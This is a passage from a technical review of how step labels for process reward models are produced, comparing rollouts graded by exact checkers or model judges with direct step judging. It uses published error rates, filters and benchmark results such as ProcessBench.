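| Qwen3-30B, ordinary prompt with marking scheme | 15% | 15% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ordinary prompt | 8% | 21% | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, strict prompt | 0.4% | 74% | 0.26 | none |

The first two rows describe the same model grading the same proofs with different prompts. Changing the prompt barely affects J, but it raises the success rate at which a majority label turns positive from 0.20 to 0.89. If someone switched prompts halfway through labeling, the labels from before and after the switch would mean quite different things.

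Some of these errors occur because the judge and the benchmark use different standards. The ordinary prompt instructs the judge to pass a proof worth 5 points, but the benchmark's passing score is 6. The strict prompt requires a rigorous justification for every step, so the judge can reject proofs that deserve 6 points. Matching the judge's instructions to the definition of "acceptable" is probably one of the easiest ways to reduce errors.

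Only the last row has an α below 1.3%, the limit for keeping wrong positive hard labels under 10% with eight rollouts. If errors are independent, a hopeless prefix would get a positive hard label about 3% of the time and a prefix with v = 0.5 about 68% of the time. Majority labels would all be negative. But an α of 0.4% means only one or two wrong acceptances among 335 flawed proofs, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

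### Strictness is not the same as skill

A judge can become stricter without getting better at finding errors. Mahdavi and colleagues also tested their judges on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to 19 hard problems with known answers. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-30B accepted 67% of the solutions with right answers and 44% of those with wrong ones. With the strict prompt, it accepted 16% and 8%, and J fell from 0.23 to 0.07.

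Some rejected solutions may have reached the right answer by bad reasoning, so these figures probably understate J. Still, the strict prompt looked much better on the proofs than here.

Training the judge on human-graded proofs had a similar effect. On *ProofBench*, the trained judge's J rose from 0.51 to about 0.60 with the ordinary prompt. On the hard problems it accepted 17% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so J was again about 0.07. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the training mostly taught the judge to detect stylistic faults, such as missing justifications.

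Even a strong judge makes too many false-positive errors for hard labels to be reliable. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 critically flawed proofs of two difficult olympiad problems, and it accepted seven, or about 15%. At that rate, a prefix whose eight rollouts were all wrong would still get a positive hard label 72% of the time, assuming independent errors. Giving GPT-5 a reference solution didn't fix this, and neither did taking the majority of five verdicts, which suggests that the errors were systematic. However, two problems are a small sample.

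How much a judge's bias matters depends on how the labels are used. For *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) needed a cheap judge to train a small model to write proofs. They compared candidate judges on 438 human-graded solutions to 22 problems, after subtracting each problem's average score from its solutions' scores. This removes any constant generosity, which doesn't affect their training because the training method compares solutions to the same problem.

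Even with the best prompt, GPT-OSS-20B's grades differed from the human graders' by an average of 1.21 points on a seven-point scale. In another test, which used Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the standard, it did about as well as the much larger GPT-OSS-120B (1.19 against 1.16).

This is a sensible way to choose a judge for ranking steps that follow the same prefix. It could choose badly for labels with a fixed threshold, because a judge that gives every proof two extra points would get the same result as one that gives no extra points.

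### Error rates change with the writer and the problem

The derivations for soft labels preserve the order of steps only if α and β are the same for every prefix. The best evidence on whether they are comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models graded one another's solutions without reference answers. The tasks covered mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning, and all had known answers, so the researchers could check the verdicts.

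The rise in α from 0.32 to 0.83 in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from this study, in which Qwen2.5-72B graded mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so differences in the problems don't explain the rise. The pattern held in all three domains and for nearly all judges.

Stronger models contradict themselves less often and make fewer other visible mistakes, so their wrong solutions read more like correct ones. A newer judge than those in the study would probably catch more errors, but a newer completer would also write errors that are harder to catch. Audits of older judge-completer pairs are therefore weak evidence about the α of a new pair.

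Using one model as both completer and judge may be a poor choice too. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of four models were least accurate when judging their own proofs. o3 was 76.9% accurate on its own proofs and 84.8% to 87.8% accurate on those of the other three. They report only accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the models were too lenient with their own work.

Difficulty mainly affects β. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which fails when they can't solve it. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. The share of wrong solutions that judges caught did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty.

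Suppose α is 0.30 on both easy and hard problems. With β = 0.006, J is 0.69, and a step that raises the success rate by 0.25 raises the expected soft label by 0.17. With β = 0.49, J is 0.21, and the same step raises the label by only 0.05, so detecting the improvement takes roughly ten times as many rollouts.

This variation distorts comparisons between steps less within a single solution than across solutions. All steps of one solution belong to the same problem, so β may be similar for each of them, and the labels could still rank them in the right order. But a PRM trained on many problems would learn from labels whose scale changes with difficulty.

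On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time on average, balanced accuracy leveled off at around 0.65 as judges became more capable, so J was about 0.3. On equally hard reasoning problems in natural language, Zhou and colleagues found accuracy below chance. J was therefore negative, and soft labels from such a judge would tend to rank worse steps above better ones.

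These judges had no reference answers. Gupta and Joshi still consider it a hypothesis that checkers with references also get worse as the writer improves. A reference should at least help with hard problems, since the judge no longer has to solve them.

### Different judges make the same mistakes

One possible remedy is to use several judges from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people.

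The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula used for the effective number of rollouts, nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94% accuracy. On two similar data sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Human grades may therefore be more useful for finding a good judge than for checking a larger panel.

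Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the simulation and the real panel, or 13.5% with finer difficulty levels. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, which would miss any item that is easy for people but hard for every model.

Classifying pairs of sentences is quite different from grading a long solution, but the result was similar on a task closer to grading. When the models chose the better of two responses, the nine judges' votes were worth about two independent ones. If the same correlation applied to rollouts, rotating through four judges would be worth about 1.8 independent judges. Rotation would still cancel some individual quirks, but a flaw that misleads one judge would often mislead the others.

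### What happens after a flawed step

All of these audits used separately written answers, while the rollouts used to label a step share a prefix. Zhou and colleagues graded up to eight solutions per problem from the same model, but each solution started from the beginning.

None of these studies measured how often a judge errs on continuations of a flawed prefix. The closest evidence comes from case studies by Zhou and colleagues, in which strong models made an early mistake, such as missing a case, then built a consistent argument on it, and judges accepted the result. A completer that continues from a flawed prefix may build a similarly consistent argument, which would raise α for the prefixes that should get low labels.

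Researchers could test this in mathematics without new human grading, because PRM800K already contains solutions in which people marked the faulty steps. They could sample rollouts from just before and just after the first faulty step, use a program to find the ones with wrong answers, and show these to a judge that doesn't have the answer key. If the judge accepted a larger share of the wrong results from after the faulty step, α would depend on the prefix in the way that reverses rankings.

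## How well rollout labels match human step labels when answers can be checked

Rollout labels contain errors even when an exact checker grades the answers, so a judge-based data set would contain some errors even if the judge were perfect. Several teams have measured these errors in mathematics by comparing rollout labels with people's labels of whether each step is correct. These comparisons count a rollout label as wrong whenever it disagrees with the human label, even if it estimates the success rate v perfectly.

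### Math-Shepherd's check on 160 steps

Math-Shepherd labeled 160 steps from grade-school word problems by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, 86% of the hard labels matched the human labels. The sample is small, so the true figure could be between about 80% and 91%. A 13-billion-parameter completer reached 85%, while older methods that compared each step with reference solutions reached at most 75.6%.

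More rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, because a wrong step gets a positive label if even one rollout reaches the correct answer, whether by luck or by fixing the mistake. If each rollout from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer (v = 0.1), the step gets a positive label 34% of the time with four rollouts and 81% of the time with 16. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew, but PRMs trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

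The 86% figure probably overstates the agreement to expect on new problems. The 160 steps came from a standard training set, and the completer had been trained on an expanded version of it. A second completer, which hadn't seen the questions those steps came from, produced labels that matched the human ones much less closely. Tasks that need a judge rarely come with many solved examples, so their completers will usually be more like the second one.

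### First errors placed too early or too late

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, tested how well rollout labels locate the first error in ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. They ran eight rollouts per step and took the first step with no successful rollouts as the predicted error. The prediction was wrong for 56.2% of solutions with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

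Locating an error is harder than labeling one step, so this result isn't directly comparable to Math-Shepherd's, which looks much better. To find an error at step 6, the method must label all six steps correctly. If each label is right 86% of the time, independently of the others, that happens 40% of the time.

Some predictions placed the first mistake too early, mostly on questions that the completer rarely solved, where it failed even when the steps it was given were correct. Others placed it too late, because the completer corrected the first mistake and failed only after a later one. For the stronger Qwen model, late predictions were concentrated on questions it usually solved. A stronger completer therefore makes fewer early predictions but more late ones, and Ding and colleagues argue that labels are best when the completer's ability matches the difficulty of the question.

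Their denoising method measures the completer's success rate on the whole question, which they call self-confidence, and keeps only questions where this rate is high. It uses solutions with right answers as positive examples without labeling their steps, and runs rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. The last two steps before the predicted error get soft labels instead of hard ones, in case the error came earlier. The method divides each soft label by the self-confidence and caps the result at 1, so that a step doesn't get a low label just because the question is hard.

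In the seat-counting example, the completer succeeded 7, 2 and 0 times out of 8 after steps 1, 2 and 3. If it also solves the whole problem 7 times out of 8, the labels become 1, 0.29 and 0. Step 2, which contains the slip, had a positive hard label, but its new label is fairly low.

Denoising cut the share of noisy samples from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen. A soft label doesn't mark where the error is, so presumably much of this drop comes from discarding hard questions. Qwen, the stronger completer, ended up with more noise. This makes sense because the method keeps the questions Qwen solves easily, and Qwen repairs most mistakes on those questions.

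A PRM trained on the denoised labels averaged 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the same model trained on PRM800K's human labels. The score combines how often a PRM finds the first error in flawed solutions with how often it accepts correct ones. On one set of olympiad problems, however, the PRM trained on rollout labels accepted only 47.8% of the correct solutions, while the one trained on human labels accepted 87.3%. We would expect this gap if many sound steps had negative labels because the completer couldn't finish the problem.

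### Right answers with wrong steps

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect an error in a solution that reaches the right answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) shows that such solutions are still fairly common with frontier models. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a real error.

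The same study shows that human labels are also imperfect. In a pilot, six annotators read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained it, or 64% allowing a difference of one step. ProcessBench problems are generally easier than these, so its labels are probably more reliable, but people might also disagree about some of the hard problems where predictions were counted as "late" or "early".

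### Discounting repaired mistakes

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues tested seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family on part of PRM800K's test set. The hard labels matched the human ones only 61.0% to 66.5% of the time. Larger completers didn't do better. One with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. Math-Shepherd found that larger completers did better, perhaps because its completers were weak enough that failing to finish was the bigger problem.

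To deal with repairs, Xie and colleagues had a second language model read each successful rollout and decide whether a later step explicitly corrected the step being labeled. If so, the rollout counted as a failure for that step. In the seat-counting example, both successful rollouts from step 2 recomputed 9 × 15, so both would count as failures and step 2 would correctly get a negative hard label.

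The correction raised accuracy for every completer, by 1.4 to 7.2 percentage points with a 7-billion-parameter reader and by 1.4 to 10.0 points with a 14-billion-parameter reader. The corrected labels still disagreed with human labels about 30% of the time. The correction can only change successes to failures, so it can't fix the label of a sound step that the completer can't finish.

To correct the remaining errors, they trained a PRM on the corrected labels and replaced any label that differed sharply from the PRM's score, repeating this over several rounds of training. The average ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 with the repair correction and 57.4 after relabeling. In one solution, a step treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, the one trained on corrected labels gave it 42.6, and relabeling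 lowered that to 35.8.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the success counts alone. In training, steps labeled positive with very few successful rollouts behaved like negative steps mislabeled as positive, often because the completer had corrected itself later.

### Keeping the labels that two completers agree on

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that weak and strong completers make different mistakes. In its example, a solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. The weak completer continues from this error and gets a meaningless fraction, while the strong one starts again when the numbers don't work and finds the right answer. The weak completer therefore correctly labels the step as wrong, but the strong completer's label would be more reliable on a sound, difficult step.

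One method labels each step with two completers, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, and keeps only the steps on which their hard labels agree. In a test on 50 problems from PRM800K, with eight rollouts per step, Mistral-7B's labels were 78.2% accurate and Qwen2.5-72B's were 83.4% accurate. Where the two agreed, accuracy was 94.1%.

These three figures are enough to work out how many steps the filter discards. When two yes-or-no labels disagree, exactly one is right. If D is the share of steps with a disagreement, both labels are right on (0.782 + 0.834 − D)/2 of the steps, which must equal 94.1% of the 1 − D steps that remain. Solving for D gives 0.30. The same calculation works for the other pairs they tested:

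| Pair of completers | Accuracy where they agree | Steps kept | Both wrong | Both wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak | 82.3% | 90% | 16% | 4% |
| Two strong | 85.6% | 96% | 14% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 94.1% | 70% | 4% | 4% |

Two completers of similar strength make mostly the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence that a label is correct. The errors of a weak and a strong completer coincide about as often as expected by chance. Keeping only the steps on which those two agree discards 30% of the steps, probably the more informative ones, such as those with subtle errors that only a strong model can repair.

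Filtering the training examples slightly improved the process reward model (PRM). On MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, a PRM trained on 5,000 filtered examples reached 74.1% when choosing among eight solutions, compared with 73.1% for one trained on 5,000 random examples.

According to Wang, Liu and colleagues, 76% of the steps in PRM800K are labeled good, 12% neutral and 12% bad. If neutral steps count as correct, labeling every step positive would be right 88% of the time, and this baseline is more accurate than either completer alone. Differences in which steps each team sampled and how it treated neutral ones may also explain why accuracy on PRM800K was around 80% in this study and below 67% in Xie and colleagues'. The figures are more useful for comparing methods within a study than for comparing studies.

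### Whether labels should measure correctness at all

Part of this disagreement with human labels is an error only if step correctness is the right target. Xie and colleagues think it is, because whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also aims for step correctness. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the whole prefix instead, so once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix that extends it also counts as wrong.

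Math-Shepherd defines a step's quality as its potential to reach the right answer, which makes the success rate the target. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, arguing that a PRM scores a partial solution before anyone knows how it will continue. They use the number of successes out of 16 rollouts to train a PRM that predicts both the success rate and how reliable that prediction is. Using both outputs to choose among 16 solutions improved average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over an ordinary PRM.

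In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue against using either step correctness or success rate as a training reward. A model may need to write trivial or repetitive steps before it finds a solution, so rewarding correctness alone may not help it find one. If success rate is the reward, an empty remark after a promising prefix still gets a high value. They propose rewarding progress, the change in success rate from one step to the next, measured with a separate model.

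The 2025 paper *Linking Process to Outcome* defines a solution as entering a wrong state when it can no longer reach the correct answer. By that definition, the error "9 × 15 = 125" does not put a solution in a wrong state if the model can still correct it.

Whether labels should measure the model's chance of success or the correctness of each step depends on how someone will use them. If a model is choosing which of several partial solutions to continue, the labels should reflect its own chance of finishing each one, and a sound reduction to a lemma it can't prove is no help. But if a person wants to know where a proof goes wrong, it doesn't matter that the model would probably repair the error later. Success rates also go out of date as training improves the model, but labels for whether a step is correct don't.

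SCAN's best PRM tied with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B when choosing among eight solutions, at 70.1% on average, but scored 59.1 against Qwen's 73.5 on ProcessBench, which tests error location. The Qwen model's training data combined rollouts with a large model's direct judgments of each step.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using PRM scores only for relative comparisons and judging whether a solution succeeded by its checked answer, because absolute scores can reward fluent solutions that are wrong.

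### Adding a judge's errors

No published experiment seems to have replaced the exact checker with a judge on the same rollouts and compared the resulting labels with human step labels. The closest is the repair correction, where a language model reads the rollouts but success still depends on matching the answer key. Without that comparison, we have to reason from the separate errors.

Overall accuracy could be badly misleading in such an experiment. Suppose 88% of steps are sound. With an exact checker, the hard labels are positive for 85% of the sound steps and negative for 60% of the wrong ones. Now use a judge with α = 0.25, and assume that every prefix with a negative label is one the completer can never finish. With eight rollouts and independent errors, 90% of those labels turn positive, while nearly all the others stay positive:

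| | Exact checker | Judge, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps with a positive label | 85% | 98.5% |
| Wrong steps with a negative label | 60% | 6% |
| Accuracy on all steps | 82% | 87% |

Accuracy rises because the judge approves some wrong answers, which happens to give the correct label to many sound steps from which the completer couldn't reach a correct answer. But the labels now miss nearly all the wrong steps, so a useful test would have to report results for sound and wrong steps separately.

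The repair correction should also work well with a judge, since deciding whether a later step corrects an earlier one doesn't require the answer. It could even keep a judge that reads the whole solution from penalizing the step that makes the repair. If we tell the judge to ignore repaired mistakes and apply the correction separately, the step with the original mistake loses credit and the step that repairs it doesn't. The correction doesn't help when the mistake is never repaired and the judge still approves the solution.

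The agreement filter works with a judge only under a suitable label rule. For example, suppose the strong completer repairs a wrong step half the time and the weak one never does. With an exact checker, the strong completer almost always gives the step a positive hard label and the weak one gives it a negative label, so the filter drops it. With a judge at α = 0.25, the weak completer's label is also positive 90% of the time, so the filter usually keeps the step with the wrong label. Under the majority rule, the weak completer's label is wrongly positive only 3% of the time. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. If the wrong step itself misleads the judge, the judge can make the same error on both completers' solutions, and agreement between them then doesn't protect against a wrong label.

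Discarding positive steps with only one or two approvals out of eight is also more useful with a strict judge. At α = 0.05, this rule removes 98% of the wrong positive hard labels on hopeless prefixes, but if β = 0.10, it also discards 56% of prefixes with v = 0.25. The rule isn't enough with a looser judge, because at α = 0.25 a hopeless prefix gets three or more approvals 32% of the time.

SCAN relies more on the exact checker. With a judge in its place, SCAN's self-confidence filter would use the judge's approval rate on the whole question, which can be high even if the completer never succeeds. With the judge that wrongly accepted 83% of a strong model's bad solutions, a question that this model can never solve would usually pass a cut-off of 0.75, and SCAN would then treat the accepted solutions as fully correct.

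Dividing by self-confidence fails too, but we can repair it if α is known. Let q₀ be the approval rate from the question alone and v₀ the corresponding success rate. Then

(q − α)/(q₀ − α) = Jv/(Jv₀) = v/v₀

With α = 0.25, J = 0.65 and v₀ = 0.5, a prefix that cannot lead to a correct answer scores 0.25/0.575 = 0.43 without subtracting α and 0 after subtracting it. J cancels, so β need not be measured. The correction works only if both error rates stay the same throughout the solution, and its result is very noisy when q₀ is close to α.

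Measuring progress also removes a constant α. Li, Huang and colleagues model the number of successes, which can show how uncertain a predicted approval rate is but not whether the judge is biased. The relabeling in Xie and colleagues' method has the same limitation. It looks for labels that differ from the PRM's predictions, and a PRM trained on a judge's consistent mistakes will tend to repeat them.

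Lucky answers are the only kind of error a judge could reduce, since it can read the reasoning and an exact checker can't. Giving the judge the right answer may not help it catch them. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the physics solutions with and without the correct answer. When a solution's answer was wrong, having the correct answer raised the share of flawed solutions the models flagged by 30 percentage points. When a solution reached the right answer through an error, the share fell by 8 points, but the margin of error included no change.

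## Sampling completions compared with judging the step directly

Anyone who uses a language model to grade finished results could also ask it which steps of a solution are sound. At eight completions per step, labeling a ten-step solution by sampling takes 80 completions and 80 judgments, while a single call to the judge can label all ten steps. Sampling is worth the extra computation only if it produces clearly better labels.

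### When rollouts could beat a direct verdict

Sampling completions may produce better labels than judging the step directly, for three reasons. First, a finished result may be easier to judge than a fragment. For example, a traveler can tell whether a booked trip suits them more easily than whether the agent's third search was a good idea. Second, later events can reveal what a step was worth. In CollabLLM's example of splitting a text file into words, a judge rating single replies preferred the one that wrote a program prematurely, but a few simulated turns reversed the ranking. Third, averaging several verdicts removes some of the judge's random errors.

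Judging a step directly takes little compute and is meant to measure whether the step is correct. The verdict doesn't depend on whether a model completing the solution can fix a mistake or finish a hard problem.

An example shows how these advantages trade off. The judge's approval rates for rollouts from a sound step and a flawed one differ by J times the difference in the rollouts' success rates. Suppose the judge has α = β = 0.10 on finished results, so J = 0.80, and completions succeed 70% of the time after the sound step and 40% after the flawed one. The judge then approves 66% and 42% of the rollouts. With eight independent rollouts and the majority rule, the sound step gets a positive label 73% of the time and the flawed one 21% of the time, a gap of 0.52.

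A direct judge would match that gap in one call if it accepted 76% of sound steps and 24% of flawed ones. So it can be much worse at judging steps than the other judge is at judging results and still produce equally good labels.

Rollouts do much better when the completer cannot recover from a mistake. If the mistake lowers the success rate from 90% to zero, the gap after eight rollouts is 0.96, which would be hard for a direct judge to match. This advantage shrinks as the completer repairs mistakes more often.

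### Rollouts with an answer key against a judge reading the steps

Zhang and colleagues came closest to comparing the two methods directly. They labeled the steps of 860,000 mathematics solutions twice, once by grading rollouts against the known answers, as in Math-Shepherd, and once by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read the solutions and judge each step. They trained a PRM on each set of labels and compared both with a PRM trained on about 264,000 human-labeled samples from PRM800K.

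The table gives their ProcessBench scores. Each score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. The four problem sets range from grade-school level (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH).

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with exact answers | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
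| Judge reading each step | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The judge's labels did better on average, but the result depended on the difficulty of the problems. On grade-school problems, the rollout-trained PRM found 62.3% of the first errors and the judge-trained one found 44.0%. On OlympiadBench, the rollout-trained PRM found 12.7% of the errors and accepted 41.3% of the correct solutions, while the judge-trained PRM found 24.7% and accepted 97.1%. As with SCAN's PRM, the rollout-trained PRM's low acceptance of correct solutions suggests that completers often failed after correct steps. This supports direct judging, which doesn't depend on the completer.

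An exact checker graded the rollouts in this experiment, which wouldn't be possible for an essay or a tutoring session, and they still did worse than judging the steps directly. Replacing the checker with a language model judge would probably widen the gap on hard problems, although some of the judge's wrong approvals would give credit to sound steps that the completer couldn't finish correctly.

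This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, ProcessBench measures step correctness, which the direct judge was asked about but rollouts estimate only indirectly. Second, a PRM's score is an imperfect measure of the quality of its training labels. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 when used directly on ProcessBench, almost 15 points more than the smaller PRM trained on its verdicts. Training evidently lost much of the judge's ability, and it may have lost a different amount with the rollout labels.

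The order reversed when the PRMs selected the best of eight solutions. The rollout-trained PRM reached 65.9% accuracy, the judge-trained one 65.3% and the human-trained one 64.9%. None of them beat a simple majority vote over the eight answers, which reached 66.2% accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this test favors a PRM that accepts bad reasoning, since only the final answer counts. They tested PRMs on ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's public rollout labels found the error in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four problem sets, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.

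The test also barely distinguishes good PRMs from bad ones. In a separate comparison in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Math-Shepherd's PRM averaged 60.4% when choosing among eight solutions, and Zhang and colleagues' final 7-billion-parameter PRM averaged 60.6%. On ProcessBench, the same two models scored 31.5 and 73.5.

The best way to combine a PRM's step scores into one score for the solution also depended on how its training data was labeled. PRMs trained on rollout labels chose solutions better with the last step's score alone, while those trained on judge or human labels did better with the product or minimum of the step scores. This makes sense because a rollout label already predicts how the whole solution will end, so multiplying these predictions counts the same outcome several times.

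### Keeping the solutions on which both methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two methods in a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

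In this experiment, the filter made the training data more efficient but not clearly more accurate than using the judge alone. It also saved no labeling, because both methods had to label all the data before the team discarded 60% of it. Someone who already has the judge's labels would gain little by adding rollouts just to match them.

The results look better at a larger scale. Hard and soft labels performed about equally before the team filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million, but hard labels were clearly better afterward. The team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on consensus data, scored 12 points higher on ProcessBench than the judge that had helped filter the data. This suggests that combining the two methods can produce a model better than the judge, although the larger and more varied set of solutions probably explains part of the gain.

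As with Athena's agreement filter, the protection would be weaker if the same judge also graded the rollouts. Suppose each method misses 30% of flawed steps. If the misses are independent, both methods miss 9% and both catch 49%, so about 16% of the flawed steps the filter keeps are mislabeled. If the same persuasive steps mislead the judge in both roles, the filter removes none of the misses and the figure stays at 30%.

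Filtering also favors short solutions. If two labelers independently agree on each step 95% of the time, they agree on every step in 60% of ten-step solutions but only 21% of thirty-step ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, found this effect with two model labelers and no rollouts. They had one model write a check of each solution and kept it only if it agreed with existing labels. Requiring agreement on the steps left 94,156 training examples, while requiring agreement only on the final verdict left 171,780.

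The step-by-step examples that passed the consensus filter were noticeably shorter than the test solutions. Across 14 subjects, the verifier trained on them tended to help less where the difference in length was larger, with a correlation of −0.625. People often want step labels because their tasks are long, so a consensus filter's effect on length is worth checking.

Some teams pool the two kinds of labels. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) trains a PRM on 100,000 examples labeled by rollouts and 100,000 labeled by GPT-4o. Pooling keeps the long solutions, but also keeps the errors of both methods and mixes two definitions of a good step.

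### Using rollouts to train a direct judge

Rollouts and direct judging can also work in sequence. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used rollout labels to train a judge that reads one step at a time and, once trained, needs no rollouts.

They first taught a model to divide its solutions into chunks that each serve a single purpose, which cut the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 for their 7-billion-parameter model. They then sampled 16 rollouts from each chunk, and a program checked the answers. Labeling took about 14 days on eight A100 processors. The judge reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new one, writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward when its verdict matches the rollout label.

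The team compared this judge with an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels. They also tried three ways of turning success counts into labels. The first is the usual hard label. The second adds a bonus for raising the chance of success, and the third divides the success rate after the chunk by the rate before it and requires the ratio to exceed 0.7. These are the ProcessBench averages for the 7-billion-parameter models:

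| Label rule | Classifier | Reasoning judge | Reasoning judge, majority of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 38.9 | 53.8 | 55.8 |
| Success rate plus progress | 39.7 | 61.9 | 64.1 |
| Ratio of success rates | 35.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 |

The classifier's scores are close to the 40.1 that Zhang and colleagues got from rollout labels. But the reasoning judge reached 61.9 with the same kind of labels, so a low score for a rollout-trained PRM doesn't prove that the labels contain little information.

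Much of the gain probably comes from the judge's existing ability to check mathematics. With ratio labels, removing the written reasoning lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's score by 12.6 points but a 1.5-billion-parameter judge's by only 1.9. A capable model may need the labels mainly to learn how strict to be, in which case many individual label errors would have little effect. Label errors would be a greater concern if a model judge had graded the rollouts, because the grader's errors could follow a pattern that the new judge can learn.

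Xiong and colleagues trained on equal numbers of positive and negative labels. Without this balancing, the ratio-trained judge's score fell from 60.5 to 47.9 because it accepted too many steps. If the model grading the completions were lenient, positive labels would be even more common and negative ones rarer, so balancing would leave less data for training.

The ratio rule has the same problem as SCAN's division by self-confidence, and subtracting α first would again fix it. With the judge from the 200-result example, a step that halves the success rate from 0.5 to 0.25 has an approval ratio of 0.72, so it wrongly gets a positive label.

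### Direct verdicts can be averaged too

Direct judgments can be averaged too, so averaging isn't an advantage of rollouts over direct judging. In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) generated eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems and had Qwen3-32B check every solution 16 times without the correct answer. They took the majority verdict for each step, then trained a PRM on a written check that matched the majority at every step.

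| Labels used for training | ProcessBench average |
|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 |
| 16 checks, majority on the final verdict | 66.6 |
| 16 checks, majority on each step | 67.5 |
| Checks with the correct answer supplied | 66.4 |

Voting on each step added 3.6 points. For a process reward model that also writes out its reasoning, the gain was 5.9 points, from 59.8 to 65.7. Sixteen checks covered every step of a solution, so voting took far fewer calls than rollouts would.

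Reference answers still appear useful, since supplying one added 2.5 points over an ordinary single check. The voting method used 16 checks per solution, while the version with the reference answer apparently used one, so voting with the answer available might have done better still.

The judge in SPARK also read the complete solution, so it could take steps 4 to 10 into account when it judged step 3. This gives direct judging some information about where a step leads, without sampling extra completions. But the solution contains only one continuation of the step, which can't show whether a bad ending was likely.

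Voting also leaves systematic errors in place when a model judges the step directly, and Xiong and colleagues gained only 1.3 to 2.2 points from a majority vote over eight judgments. Sampling more completions doesn't necessarily fix the errors in completion-based labels either. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, those labels differed substantially from human ones at every sample size tested.

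*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes another way to improve direct verdicts. The method asks a language model to mark each step with a plus or a minus and records the probability the model assigns to each mark. To score a step as the possible first error, it multiplies the probability of a plus at every earlier step by the probability of a minus at that step.

Suppose the model assigns plus probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.40 to the three steps of the seat-counting solution. An error at step 1 then scores 0.05, one at step 2 scores 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67, one at step 3 scores 0.17, and no error scores 0.11. The method therefore selects step 2, which contains the slip, without an answer key or rollouts.

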